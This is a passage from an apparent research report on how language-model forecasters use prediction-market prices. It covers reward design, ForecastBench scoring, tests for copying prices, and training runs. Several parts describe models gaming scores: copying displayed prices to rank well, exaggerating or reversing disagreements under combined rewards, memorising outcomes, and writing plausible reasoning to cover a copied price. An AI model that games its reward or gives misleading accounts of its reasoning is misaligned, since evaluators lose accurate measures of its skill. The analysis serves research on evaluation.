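This kind of exaggeration is harmless only while the combination rule stays the same. If a user takes the 77% report at face value, that forecast is 0.0136 worse than the best one, over five times the loss from copying the crowd.

Refitting the weight to past results would correct the exaggeration but wouldn't reward honesty. Let d be the model's forecast minus the price, and e the price minus the outcome. If M is the average of d × e and A is the average of d², Tiwari and colleagues show that the best weight on the model is −M/A and the combination value is M²/A. Doubling every disagreement doubles M and quadruples A, so the combination value stays the same. A model that reversed every disagreement, for example by reporting 55% when it believed 65% and the price was 60%, would also earn as much as an honest one, because the fitted weight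 would be negative.

The simplest alternative is to show the model the price and treat its report as the final forecast. The report then doesn't need to be combined with the price, and an ordinary proper reward makes q the best report.

Another option is to ask the model how much its evidence should change the odds. The trainer multiplies the market's odds by the model's answer and scores the resulting probability. If the price is 60% and the model answers 2, the final forecast is 75%. The model's best answer is the factor that turns the market's probability b into its own probability q. That is also what the trainer asked for, so honesty is optimal. This can work even with the price hidden. The model should answer 1 for the poll, because traders already know about it, and about 1.5 for a favourable court filing.

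Asking each model for the factor by which its evidence multiplies the market's odds also helps when combining several models' forecasts. Suppose the market price is 60% and two models have each found different evidence that doubles the odds. Both correctly report 75%, so their average is also 75%. Multiplying the market's odds by both factors gives 86%, the probability that the combined evidence supports. If the models have found the same evidence, multiplying by both factors counts it twice.

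Copying makes averages even less informative, because copiers add no new evidence and reduce the weight of everyone else's. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) cites earlier research on human crowds that found that seeing other people's predictions could make opinions less diverse and the combined forecast less accurate.

The hedge fund Numerai has paid for contributions of this kind for years. Data scientists submit predictions about stocks and stake cryptocurrency on them, and the fund trades on a stake-weighted combination called the Meta Model. Numerai's *Meta Model Contribution (MMC)* explains how the fund measures what a submission adds. The fund puts the submission and the Meta Model on the same scale, removes the part of the submission that the Meta Model can predict linearly, and multiplies what remains by the stocks' results. A copy of the Meta Model scores zero because nothing remains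 after the removal.

Like averaging with the price, this score favours exaggerated disagreement. Suppose a submission is 0.8 times the Meta Model plus 0.6 times an original signal, and the two are uncorrelated, each with a variance of 1. If the original signal would score 0.02 on its own, the mixture scores 0.012. Submitting only the original signal earns more, even if the mixture predicts stocks better. That suits Numerai, which adds the common part itself, but the highest-scoring submission isn't the best stand-alone forecast.

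Numerai also pays for accuracy, which limits this effect. According to Numerai's *Staking*, payouts in its main tournament before November 2026 depended on three times a submission's correlation with the target plus fifteen times its contribution. If the correlation score is treated as a simple covariance, the most profitable mixture has a ratio of original signal to Meta Model six times as high as it would be if Numerai paid only for accuracy. On November 6, 2026, Numerai switched to revised versions of the two scores, with multipliers of 8 and 32.

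Numerai has also tried to measure each participant's effect on the fund's portfolio. Its first method, described in *True Contribution Details*, recalculated the portfolio without each participant in turn. The results depended heavily on how much people had staked, and anyone with no stake scored zero. Numerai then measured how the portfolio's return would respond to a small change in each stake.

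A similar reward for probability forecasts would backfire. If the trainer combines the model's forecast p with the price b and gives the forecast a tiny weight, the Brier loss falls by 2(p − b)(y − b) per unit of weight, where y is the outcome. This is also the formula for the profit from staking in proportion to disagreement with the price, so the most rewarding report is always 0% or 100%.

### Tests that separate copying from informed deference

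A trainer can distinguish copying the crowd from deferring to it by changing one part of the prompt at a time. In the table, the evidence doubles the odds, and a model that doesn't use the price starts from 50%.

| What the model sees | Copying | Informed deference | Ignoring the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of 60% from before the evidence appeared | 60% | 75% | 67% |
| Price of 60% from after traders absorbed the evidence | 60% | 60% | 67% |
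| Price of 70% from before the evidence appeared | 70% | 82% | 67% |
| No price | No number to copy | 67% | 67% |

The most useful test is to give the forecaster an outdated price. The first two rows show the same price and evidence, and differ only in when the market set the price. A forecaster that copies the price gives the same answer in both rows, even though informed deference requires different answers.

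Changing the displayed price identifies models that ignore it, but doesn't by itself distinguish a model that copies the price from an informed forecaster that takes it into account. When the price is raised from 60% to 70%, the copier's forecast rises by ten points and the informed forecaster's by seven, but both multiply their odds by the same factor. To tell them apart, the tester also has to look at how far each forecast is from the displayed price.

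Removing the market price from the model's input shows how well the model forecasts on its own. A large drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the model was copying the price, since an informed forecaster would also lose evidence. But if the model's forecasts without the price are no better than they were before training, it has probably learned only how to use the price.

The first two tests don't require outcomes, so they are much easier to run than measuring an edge. If a model's answers to one question have a standard deviation of five points, eight answers to each version of the prompt give the difference between versions with a standard error of 2.5 points, which is precise enough to detect a 15-point shift on a single question.

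An invented price can make the test's results misleading. If the news articles in the prompt mention odds of 60% but the displayed price is 90%, a good forecaster has reason to distrust that price. Using a real price from an earlier date, labeled with that date, avoids the contradiction.

Reading the model's explanation is a weaker test. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* warns that rewarding a model on single outcomes can lead it to rationalise them in its reasoning. A model could similarly copy the market price and then write a plausible argument for it.

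A model can depart from the market price without having any insight. In tests by Yang and colleagues, most models given market data stayed close to the market price but tended to give less extreme forecasts when that price was near certainty. If a price of 97% is right, reporting 92% gives an expected Brier score 0.0025 worse than copying the price.

Outcomes are therefore still needed to judge whether a model departs from the price by the right amount. The weight −M/A from the combination formula measures this. It is 1 if outcomes differ from the price by as much as the model's forecasts do on average, and 0 if the model's departures carry no information. At a weight of 0.5 the model should halve its departures, and at 2 it should double them. When Tao and colleagues showed Gemini 3.8 Flash the market's quotes, it kept about half of its disagreement with them. Its forecasts improved but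 remained less accurate than the price, so half was probably still too much.

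## What models add to a price they are shown

The largest body of evidence on how language models use a market price comes from ForecastBench, which shows the price to some models and withholds it from others. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the benchmark and releases 500 questions every two weeks. Half are dataset questions about regularly published figures, such as interest rates or counts of riots. The other half are market questions, which already have a price or crowd forecast on Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket or the RAND Forecasting Initiative.

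### How ForecastBench scores market questions

The institute selects the questions ten days before forecasts are due and records each market's price on that day. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger describe two leaderboards in *How well can large language models predict the future?* The baseline leaderboard tests models without tools or the price, while the tournament leaderboard supplies the price and allows any method, including web search. Entrants receive the questions on the day forecasts are due and have 24 hours to answer, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*. An entrant with search tools can therefore look up a price ten days newer than the one in the question file.

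The tournament compares each forecast with that newer price. It subtracts the market's Brier loss on the due date from the forecaster's, averages the differences, and converts the result to the 0–100 index that Kučinskas and colleagues introduced. In terms of the average edge over the due-date price, the index is

100 × (1 − √(C − edge)),

where C is the market's average loss on all the benchmark's resolved market questions. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 50, and a perfect one scores 100.

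C changes as more questions resolve, so an index from April can't be compared with one from August. The superforecasters answered their questions in July 2024, and their market index fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August. Their forecasts and their edge of 0.017 hadn't changed, but later questions had proved harder for the market, which raised C from about 0.056 to 0.077.

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes an original design in which a model that failed to answer a market question received the crowd's forecast from the due date. This was meant to stop anyone gaining an advantage by scraping market websites. But the due-date price is more accurate than the price shown in the prompt, so failing to answer scored better on average than copying the shown price. Missing forecasts now count as 50%.

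### The score for copying

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out what an entry would score by repeating a price. On 3,175 questions with both prices, the displayed price had a Brier loss of 0.084 and the due-date price 0.077. Copying the displayed price therefore has an edge of −0.008 and an index of 70.9. The table puts that next to other results from August 2026:

| Forecast on market questions | Edge over due-date price | Index |
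|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | −0.173 | 50.0 |
| ForecastBench's own model runs, no price | −0.158 | 51.5 |
| The same models, shown the price | −0.025 | 68.1 |
| Copying the displayed price | −0.008 | 70.9 |
| Copying the due-date price | 0 | 72.3 |
| Superforecaster median | +0.017 | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI, the top AI system | +0.022 | 76.6 |

The second and third rows come from a controlled comparison in which ForecastBench runs its own models twice on the same questions, once with the price in the prompt and once without. Dominus matched 2,916 pairs of forecasts from 30 such runs. Seeing the price improved 29 of the 30, with a median gain of 15.7 index points. Without it, the models were barely better than always forecasting 50%.

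Even when shown the price, the typical run scored 2.8 points less than it would have by repeating it, a shortfall of about 0.017 in Brier score. The models' departures from the price would have to be about 13 percentage points to produce that shortfall if they contained no information, and larger if they contained some.

Dominus also tested each of the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions against the market. After a correction that limits the expected share of false findings to 5%, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

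The test compares entries with the due-date price, so Dominus isn't quite right to describe this as losing to the price the entries were shown. The due-date price is more accurate, so with enough questions, an entry that exactly copied the displayed price would also count as significantly worse. Comparing entries with the copying score is fairer. On the published leaderboard, 204 of 273 entries scored at or below 70.9.

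Two entries beat the due-date price when each is tested alone: Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecaster median (p = 0.017). Of the 527 entries, 90 weren't clearly worse than the market, and if all 90 only equalled it, about two would appear to beat it by chance. Dominus argues that these two deserve to be tested alone because other people had named them weeks earlier. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human reference from the start. The argument is weaker for Cassi, because the institute singled it out for having the highest score, and the forecasts behind that score are also in Dominus's test. Cassi may well have a real edge, but it would have to be confirmed on new questions.

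The market questions also leave little room to improve on the market price, because half have a price within five points of 0% or 100%. Relative to the market, the average entry does about 0.035 better when the price is near 50% than when it is near 0% or 100%. This fits the tendency of language models to move prices toward 50% even when an extreme price is right.

### What resemblance to the price can prove

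When Bastani and colleagues released a new version of ForecastBench in October 2025, GPT-4.5 led all other models on market questions, although many newer models had entered. The team found that its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. It submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median distance from the price was half a percentage point. The team concluded that GPT-4.5 and several other models were simply copying the prices.

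For GPT-4.5 this is convincing, mainly because of the exact matches. The correlation alone would be weaker evidence, because a good forecaster that starts from a good price will also stay close to it. Suppose displayed prices vary between questions with a standard deviation of 35 points. A correlation of 0.994 still allows a model to depart from them by about four points, and if every departure were fully justified, the model would have an edge of 0.0015. That edge is small, but larger than what most models add.

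Later entries look less like exact copies. Dominus counted how often each of the leading 30 entries came within half a percentage point of a market price, and the highest shares were 67% and 58%, both for anonymous systems. Since so many prices are near 0% or 100%, an independent forecaster would sometimes come this close too, for instance by forecasting 1% when the price is 1.3%. Dominus cautions that a forecast's closeness to a price doesn't show how the system produced it. Outside entrants don't publish their prompts, and a forecast close to the due-date price could come from the displayed price, a live price or the same evidence that traders used.

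Cassi has described its method in more detail than most. According to the company's account in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds), its system searches for news, collects forecasts from several models and has another model combine them before it looks at the market price. If the combined forecast differs significantly from the price, a language model reviews the forecast and may adjust it. This step improved the system's score by nearly 0.01. If that refers to the overall score, half of which comes from dataset questions with no market price, the gain on market questions was nearly 0.02.

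In that procedure, the system forms its own forecast before it sees the price, so it isn't simply copying the market. But the procedure doesn't guarantee that the system defers for informed reasons. A reviewer that always deferred to the market would also have raised the score of a system that was less accurate than the market. It would be useful to measure how often the system keeps its own forecast after a large disagreement, and how accurate it is when it does.

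The baseline leaderboard avoids these problems by withholding the price. According to Bastani and colleagues, the best models there were improving on market questions by 0.036 a year, compared with 0.015 on the tournament leaderboard. Showing models the price had hidden more than half of the progress, because a weak model that copied it did nearly as well as a strong one. The institute told Dominus that it plans to retire the baseline leaderboard. It will then be harder to tell whether a new model forecasts better or only makes better use of the price, unless the institute keeps running its own models with and without the price.

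### The dispute over parity with superforecasters

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute tested whether each system's accuracy differed from the superforecasters' and got p-values of 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI entries, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first named system to rank above superforecasters on market questions.

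A high p-value means only that the data don't rule out equal accuracy, not that they show it. The superforecasters have only 57 resolved market questions. The 95% interval for their edge over the market is 0.002 to 0.035, and Cassi's is 0.006 to 0.040, so Cassi's lead of 0.005 over the superforecasters is small compared with the width of either interval. In its caveats, the Forecasting Research Institute similarly described the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

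Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, replied eight days later with *Not So Fast*. The company objected that the AI systems keep improving while the human forecasts date from a single exercise in July 2024. It also complained that the institute's post didn't mention the 0.994 correlation between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the prices it was shown. It added that nobody had examined whether the leading systems forecast independently or repackage market prices.

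The benchmark compares the superforecasters' edge over 2024 prices with the AI systems' edge over 2026 prices, so the age of the human forecasts matters less than it may seem. The comparison is fair if the markets were equally hard to beat in both years. Dominus partly checked this by reweighting for how close the prices were to certainty, which changed the superforecasters' edge only from 0.0173 to 0.0179. The check can't show whether a price of 70% contains more information now than it did two years ago.

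In *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, from April, Good Judgment also argues that the exercise left out the teamwork that makes superforecasters good, because participants did not work in teams. This is only partly true, as Karger and colleagues report that halfway through the nine-day exercise the 39 superforecasters moved to a group stage, where they could see and discuss each other's forecasts. An average of eight people answered each question, while Good Judgment normally assigns at least 16 and lets them update their forecasts. A better-organised team might well have scored higher.

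The complaint about copying is more serious, but the 0.994 figure is for GPT-4.5 in 2025, not the systems that led in July 2026. The superforecasters were also shown the price on all 90 of their market questions, and some mention it in their explanations. If both sides had copied it, they would have tied without either showing any skill. For market questions, improvement over the price is therefore more informative than the comparison between humans and machines, and by that measure the superforecasters and Cassi both appear to have added something.

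Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test of an AI system on US interest-rate decisions. The system only matched the market and, according to its explanations, relied heavily on market-based trackers. Superforecasters, by contrast, held their forecast at 100% before the September 2025 cut, while the market was in the low 90s. With the market at 92%, the cut gave them an edge of 0.006. But if 92% had been the right probability, a forecast of 100% would have had an expected edge of −0.006, and one decision isn't enough to tell good judgment from overconfidence.

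The institute announced a new superforecaster round for fall 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December. On November 19, Alexander (2026) still cited the July post in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* for his claim that AI forecasters equal or beat top humans on traditional questions.

In a more recent comparison, Metaculus had humans and bots answer the same new questions. In July, Good Judgment cited Metaculus's contests as ones the professionals always won by a large margin. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals now lead a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, which is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). They led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Copying a crowd forecast is a less likely explanation for the bots' progress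 here, because Metaculus doesn't give them one, although they may find one elsewhere.

### Measuring information beyond the price

Because a model with useful evidence can still lose to the market by overreacting to it, Vaticinus Research measures the information in a forecast separately, with a quantity called incremental log-likelihood. It fits one logistic regression that predicts outcomes from the price alone and another that predicts them from the price and the model's forecast together. The measure is

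(total log score using both − total log score using the price alone) / number of questions.

A model that copies the price exactly adds nothing, because its forecast contains no information beyond the price. The regression also corrects for exaggerated forecasts, as any combination with refitted weights does, so the measure would be a poor reward for honest probabilities.

Vaticinus Research reports that models in ForecastBench's regular test runs improved on the market price by an average of 0.0012 nats, and that 23 superforecasters improved on it by 0.091. A nat is the unit of a log score that uses natural logarithms. If the market price is 50%, knowing that the right probability is 52% would give roughly the models' gain, and knowing that it is 71% would give roughly the superforecasters' gain.

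The model figure comes from 370,972 forecasts in 25 rounds between July 2024 and May 2026. It didn't rise as models improved, and if anything it fell by 0.004 nats a year. The analysis also removed a statistical bias. Adding any forecast to a regression, even a random one, improves its fit to the data it was fitted on by about 1/(2N) nats per question, where N is the number of questions. With 250 questions the bias is 0.002 nats, which is more than the models' whole contribution. A typical superforecaster answered about 28 questions, which makes the bias 0.018 nats, so the correction lowered the human figure from 0.109 to 0.091.

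The human figure is much less certain because it comes from 56 questions in a single round. On those questions, the superforecasters added 0.084 nats and the models −0.003, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.004 to 0.177. Vaticinus Research calls the human result a check that the measure can detect information when it exists, and warns against reading the ratio of about 75 to 1 as a general estimate. Vaticinus develops forecasting systems, so it has some interest in showing that ordinary models fall short.

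Some of the human advantage may also come from newer information. Vaticinus Research reports a Brier loss of 0.131 for the market on the superforecasters' questions, while Dominus reports 0.100 for the due-date price on almost the same set. The most likely explanation is that Vaticinus Research used the older, displayed price. The superforecasters could follow the news for several more days after the institute recorded that price, and most of the models had no way to search. The superforecasters' median beats the older price by 0.044 and the newer one by 0.017. If so, about three fifths of their apparent edge over the displayed price came from information that was reflected in the market price by the time the forecasts were due.

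The measure can also help test whether seeing a price makes models discard their own information. Tiwari and colleagues found that showing models an outside forecast halved the amount they could add to it. Vaticinus Research compared 46 pairs of model set-ups with and without the price, and found no such loss. The average gain was 0.0008 nats without the price and 0.0028 with it. But these figures predate the bias correction, and with 256 questions a useless forecast would gain about 0.002. Neither figure is clearly different from zero, so the models had no measurable contribution that seeing the price could reduce. The experiment therefore doesn't contradict the earlier finding, and it doesn't show what would happen to a model that had information to add.

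Outside teams' systems, many of which do their own research, added 0.004 nats, about three times as much as the regular models. The difference nearly disappears without the best single round, so Vaticinus Research only hypothesizes that research, rather than a larger model, adds information to a price. The hypothesis is plausible because a model without search has to use only what it learned in training to beat traders who have read the news.

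### Prompts, search and combination

In the earnings-call experiment by Kim and colleagues, telling GPT-5.1 to start from the market price closed about three quarters of its gap to the price. The way an agent keeps track of its evidence may matter more. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* tests a system that searches for up to ten steps. At each step it updates a written record containing its current probability, the main evidence on each side and the questions still open. The paper compares it with an otherwise identical agent that keeps its search history but no such record. Both see the market price, and both average five attempts. The table gives their scores on 200 ForecastBench market questions, using the index without the adjustment for difficulty:

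| Model | No record | With record | Copying the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.9 | 84.2 | 81.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.1 | 83.1 | 81.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.4 | 79.8 | 81.5 |

Without the record, all three agents did worse than the price they were shown, even though they could search the web. The two Gemini models did better than the price once they had the record, and their improvement was too large to be plausibly due to chance. GPT-5.4 didn't benefit from the record.

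The record also reduced the standard deviation between Gemini's attempts at the same question from about ten points to three. Averaging five attempts should already have removed most of the error this variation caused, so the record probably improved the forecasts in other ways too. Failed attempts may explain part of the improvement. The paper leaves out a fourth model, Kimi K2.5, because without the record it usually failed to submit an answer and received 50% by default, while the agent with the record could fall back on its latest probability. If Gemini failed even occasionally, the same default would have exaggerated the record's benefit.

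It is still uncertain whether the best version beats the price. In the paper's main comparison, which also adjusts the final probabilities, the agent leads copying the price by 2.3 index points, but the lead isn't statistically significant. The agent was 0.1 points behind the price on the first 100 questions and 5.1 points ahead on the other 100. Its lead over a simple baseline on the whole benchmark is significant, but comes mostly from dataset questions, which have no market price. The market questions were also unusually easy, with an average loss of only 0.034 for the price.

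The paper says that giving the agent the price substantially improved its scores on market questions. Seeing the price also reduced the need for calibration. In preliminary tests with Kimi K2.5, a standard correction for over- or underconfident probabilities raised the index by 1.5 points when the model hadn't seen the crowd's forecast and by 0.7 when it had.

*AIA Forecaster* describes a system in which several agents search the news, a supervising agent reconciles their forecasts, and a statistical step then corrects for typical biases of language models. The system matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. It was less accurate than the prices of busy prediction markets, but its forecasts still received about a third of the weight when combined with those prices.

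That weight determines how the system's loss to the market compares with the gain from combining the two. If A is the average squared distance between the system's forecast and the price, and the best weight on the system is w, then

edge of the system alone = −(1 − 2w)A

gain from the combination = w²A.

A system whose best weight is between zero and a half scores worse than the market on its own, but combining its forecasts with the price improves on the market. At a weight of one third, the gain from combining is a third as large as the loss from using the system alone. If the system's forecasts typically differ from the price by 12 points, the loss is 0.0048 and the gain is 0.0016. If its forecast is 75% and the price is 60%, the best combined forecast is 65%. A system that could see the price and had learned how much weight to give its own evidence would report 65%, and its edge would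 change from −0.0048 to +0.0016 without any new evidence.

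## What training runs have taught models

ForecastBench mostly tests general-purpose models, so their failure to improve on a market price they are given doesn't show what a reward could teach them. Training runs give more direct evidence. Researchers have rewarded models for matching market prices, predicting outcomes and reasoning well, and almost all of them hid the price from the model during training. Their results show how close a model can get to the market on its own, but not whether a reward can teach it to use a price it is given.

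### Training on market prices

In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, a thesis posted in June 2026, Levy rewarded models for agreeing with the market. Levy took the 512 busiest yes-or-no markets on Polymarket, had a search model summarise the news on each, and asked small Qwen models (1.5 to 7 billion parameters) for a probability. The prompt left out the price. If the price is m and the model reports p, the reward is

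m ln p + (1 − m) ln(1 − p).

This is the log score a forecaster would expect if the market's probability, m, were exactly right, so reporting m scores highest, whatever the model's own estimate is. With the market at 60%, a report of 60% scores −0.673 and a report of 70% scores −0.696, even if the model has good evidence for 70%.

Hiding the price doesn't change this target. The reward is linear in m, so a model that can't see the price does best by reporting the price it expects on average. If a summary fits prices of 50% and 70% equally well, the best report is 60%. When prices are calibrated and traders know everything in the summary, that average is also the probability of the event given the summary, and the price is a less noisy training signal than the outcome. But if the summary contains something traders have overlooked, the reward trains the model to ignore it.

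Training raised the 1.5B model's average reward from −1.66 to −0.42, the 3B model's from −0.98 to −0.31 and the 7B model's from −1.00 to −0.41. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, scored −0.62 with the same summaries. These figures measure agreement with prices, so they don't show that any model got better at predicting events.

The gains are also less impressive than they look. Always answering 50% scores −0.69 whatever the price, so all three Qwen models did worse than that before training, and Claude was only slightly better. If the prices averaged 15%, always answering 15% would score −0.42, the same as the trained 1.5B model. Levy didn't compare the models with a constant forecast, so they may have learned little more than to avoid confident mistakes and to expect most of these events not to happen.

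Model size made no clear difference after training. Levy suspects that the summaries limited performance. One summary wrongly implied that a market on the Israel–Iran ceasefire had already resolved to Yes, and the model forecast 100% when the market price was 0.6%. With longer summaries, Claude improved much more than the small models did.

Levy also trained models on outcomes, using resolved questions from Manifold and Metaculus, and gave them a tool for reading old versions of Wikipedia pages. The models ended up answering 50% to every question. Levy blamed the noise in outcomes, but these runs also used different questions and a different source of information.

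A cleaner comparison used school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. Levy rewarded one model for getting close to the correct answer. For a second model, Levy treated the correct answer as a percentage, set the target to 100 with that probability and to 0 otherwise, and rewarded the model for getting close to the target. A third model was rewarded only for correct formatting. After 512 problems, the first model gave the correct answer about 75% of the time, the second 65% and the third 67.5%, so training on random outcomes was slightly worse than not rewarding accuracy.

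In a note dated 25 October 2026, Levy conceded that a flaw in the training method weakens the outcome-based results. All the runs divided rewards by their spread within each group of answers. With an outcome target, this gives Yes and No different weights, whereas with a price target it only rescales each question's updates, because a question has only one price. By the formula Ye and colleagues derive, the unequal weights would push a correct answer of 60% towards 69%, which may explain the poor result on the mathematics problems. They don't readily explain the collapse to 50%, because the division normally pushes forecasts away from 50%.

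The note also reports that eight of the 1,024 summaries contained the market's price or a figure close to it, including four of the 512 used for the main results. Levy calculates that these four could change an average score by at most 0.039. That calculation averages their effect over all 512 questions, but the test used only the last 128. If all four were among those 128, the limit would be 0.156, still less than the trained models' lead over Claude.

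### Mixing prices with outcomes

In their proposal for large-scale training, Lee and colleagues argue that whether market prices or outcomes are the better training target depends on how many similar events the model can learn from. For a single event, the price is usually much closer to the true probability than an outcome of 0 or 1. As the number of similar events grows, the average outcome approaches the true probability, but the average price may not.

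Suppose the true probability is 70% and the market is always five points too low on events of this kind. The average outcome of N events has a standard error of √(0.21/N), which falls to five points at N = 84. With fewer events, prices are a better target than outcomes. For American presidential elections, one of the paper's examples of sparse data, 84 events would take 336 years. Outcomes become the better target only if the market's errors lean in one direction. If the errors are random and average out to zero, prices remain better for any number of events.

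To let a model surpass the market, Lee and colleagues recommend training it on both event outcomes and market prices, with less weight on prices from markets with few participants.

The simplest mixture is a target halfway between the price and the outcome. If the market says 60% and the right probability is 70%, the model's best report under the Brier score is 65%. That still captures three quarters of the available edge (0.0075 out of 0.01), and the target varies half as much as the outcome.

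Mixing the market price into the training target reduces noise, which helps a model approach the market's accuracy but not beat it, because the model can learn about the market's errors only from outcomes. The mixed target equals the price plus half the difference between the outcome and the price. Halving that difference halves the noise, but it also halves the correction the model is supposed to learn. Distinguishing a market that is five points too low from one that is right therefore takes as many questions as before.

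### Training on outcomes

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model using the negative Brier loss as the reward. The training data was 10,000 Polymarket questions, with 100,000 generated questions added later. Each prompt contained the question and earlier news headlines, and the market price was used only as a benchmark. The model saw each question once, because repeated passes led it to memorize the outcomes.

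On 1,265 later questions, the average of seven forecasts from the best model had a Brier loss of 0.190. The untrained model scored 0.215, OpenAI's o1 scored 0.202 and the market scored 0.151. Training therefore closed about two fifths of the original gap to the market.

Turtel and colleagues also simulated buying one share of whichever side the model favoured on each question, at the last quoted price plus one cent. The trained model made $52 on $433 of purchases, and o1 made $39. Nearly all of the trained model's profit came from markets priced between 40% and 60%, where its bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. In markets where the price strongly favoured one outcome, its bets did no better than chance.

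The researchers take the profit as evidence that the trained model's forecasts contained information missing from the price. That may be right, but the untrained model made money too, which suggests that the simulated prices were easy to beat. The test excluded only questions with no trading, so some prices near 50% may have come from markets where hardly anyone had traded. A buyer might not have found anyone to sell at those prices.

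In the training run by Afifi and colleagues, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model could research 2,113 Polymarket questions by searching the web, reading pages and looking up economic data. A blocklist kept it off prediction-market sites, and two more filters removed information from after each question's cutoff date. The reward was one minus the Brier loss.

The trained model had a loss of 0.254 on 265 later questions, slightly lower than Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256. Three other commercial models did worse than Opus. Afifi and colleagues emphasise that the trained model's lead was larger on the 104 questions where the market probability was between 30% and 70%. Its loss on those was 0.274, against 0.281 for Opus.

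Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25 on both sets, better than any of these models. The crowd scored 0.189 on the full set and 0.232 on the undecided questions. The lead of 0.007 over Opus on the undecided questions could also easily be due to chance. If the two models' forecasts typically differed by 15 points, the standard error of that lead would be about 0.015.

Training reduced the model's calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128 and raised the share of questions it answered from 79% to almost 100%. The model also made fewer searches, 2.25 per question instead of 3.8. Afifi and colleagues see this as a sign of discipline, because the model stopped repeating searches after filtered or empty results. But making fewer searches doesn't mean the model found better evidence.

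### Better evidence or better probabilities

*Forecast-Dojo* can be used to study this question because every model searches the same archive of 18.8 million dated news articles. The models never see the market price. All 12 models in the main test had a worse log score than the market, with or without research tools. GPT-5.6 Sol came closest, trailing the market by 0.10 with tools and notes carried over from earlier dates, and by 0.42 without tools.

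In the environment's own training experiment, a 30-billion-parameter model learned to imitate a larger model's research and forecasts, without a reward. Its Brier loss, on a scale from 0 to 2, fell from 0.924 to 0.749. That is only slightly better than the 0.771 from giving every option the same probability, while the market scored 0.498. The paper doesn't report the trained model's log score relative to the market. But the model's ordinary log score improved by 0.86, and the market's score is the same before and after training, so the model's score relative to the market must have improved by about as much.

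Ye and colleagues used the same environment to train GLM-4.5-Air with reinforcement learning on outcomes. Its average log score started 0.726 below the market's, almost the same as a uniform forecast's, and ended 0.399 below. They trained it on several dates per event, which reduced its final Brier loss more than training on one date did. The advantage was largest for forecasts made more than two weeks before the event was settled.

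To find out what the model had learned, researchers gave the articles it had retrieved before and after training to models without search tools. Every model's Brier loss was 0.011 to 0.016 lower with the later set. Two of these models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had no connection with the training, so the later articles really were more useful. But the trained model also did better than the untrained one by about 0.06 when both read the same articles, and by 0.035 when neither read any.

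Only about a fifth of the improvement therefore came from finding better evidence. The rest came from turning evidence into better probabilities, and part of that gain was probably a better default forecast for when evidence is thin. The experiment doesn't show whether the better articles contained anything traders had missed.

In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) rewarded an agent using grades from another language model, GLM-5.2, rather than outcomes or prices. GLM-5.2 graded the agent's searches, use of evidence, inferences, probabilities and notes at each stage of its work. Invented facts earned the lowest possible reward. The case for grading the process is that outcomes reveal little about reasoning. Among 150 forecasts by leading agents, those with reasoning errors were correct about as often as those without.

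On 126 Polymarket questions, the best model trailed the market by only 0.012 in Brier loss, compared with 0.087 for the original model. Reinforcement learning accounts for a small part of that improvement. Letting the agent condense its notes and clear its context reduced the gap to 0.059 without any training, imitation training reduced it to 0.028, and reinforcement learning reduced it to 0.012. With so few questions, the gap has a standard error of about 0.01 for a model whose forecasts typically differ from the price by 15 points, so the last reduction could be due to chance. The agents also searched the live web, so they may have found and copied some market prices.

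The table shows how far each trained model got from an uninformed forecast toward the market's forecast, as a share of the distance between them. The uninformed forecast gives every possible answer the same probability.

| Run | Training signal | Brier loss after training | Uninformed forecast | Market | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues (2025) | Outcomes | 0.190 | 0.250 | 0.151 | 61% |
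| Afifi and colleagues | Outcomes | 0.254 | 0.250 | 0.189 | −7% |
| Ye and colleagues | Outcomes | 0.626 | 0.771 | 0.498 | 53% |
| *Forecast-Dojo* | Imitation of a larger model | 0.749 | 0.771 | 0.498 | 8% |
| Chai and colleagues | Graded reasoning | 0.147 | 0.250 | 0.134 | 89% |

None of the trained models beat the market. The percentages can't be used to rank the training methods, because the questions, starting models and search tools all differed. For example, Afifi and colleagues kept only questions with market probabilities between 10% and 90%, which removed the easy ones.

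### What happens when a model sees the price

Two teams have tested the same models with and without the market price. One of them, Afifi and colleagues, found that providing it lowered Brier loss by 0.055 to 0.075 for the commercial models and by about 0.04 for their own. These reductions were several times as large as any training effect they measured. With the price, every model had a loss between 0.186 and 0.215, and none reliably beat the crowd's 0.189.

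The untrained version of their model also gained about 0.04, so training without the price doesn't seem to have changed how much the model benefits from it. The model can lose that benefit by not looking up the price. In one published example, the trained model was asked whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of June 2026. It had tools for looking up the market price but never called them. It answered 20% when the crowd was at 11%, and no such meeting took place.

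*JockeyBench* (2026), a horse-racing benchmark, ran a similar comparison on 324 races. When five models were shown the betting odds, the gap between the best and worst log scores shrank from 0.30 to 0.01. Four of the five slightly outscored the odds, by 0.003 to 0.013. But a simple correction for bias in the odds, fitted to races from 2023, improved on them by 0.010, and no model did significantly better than that. The models had apparently learned to adjust the odds without adding much information about the horses.

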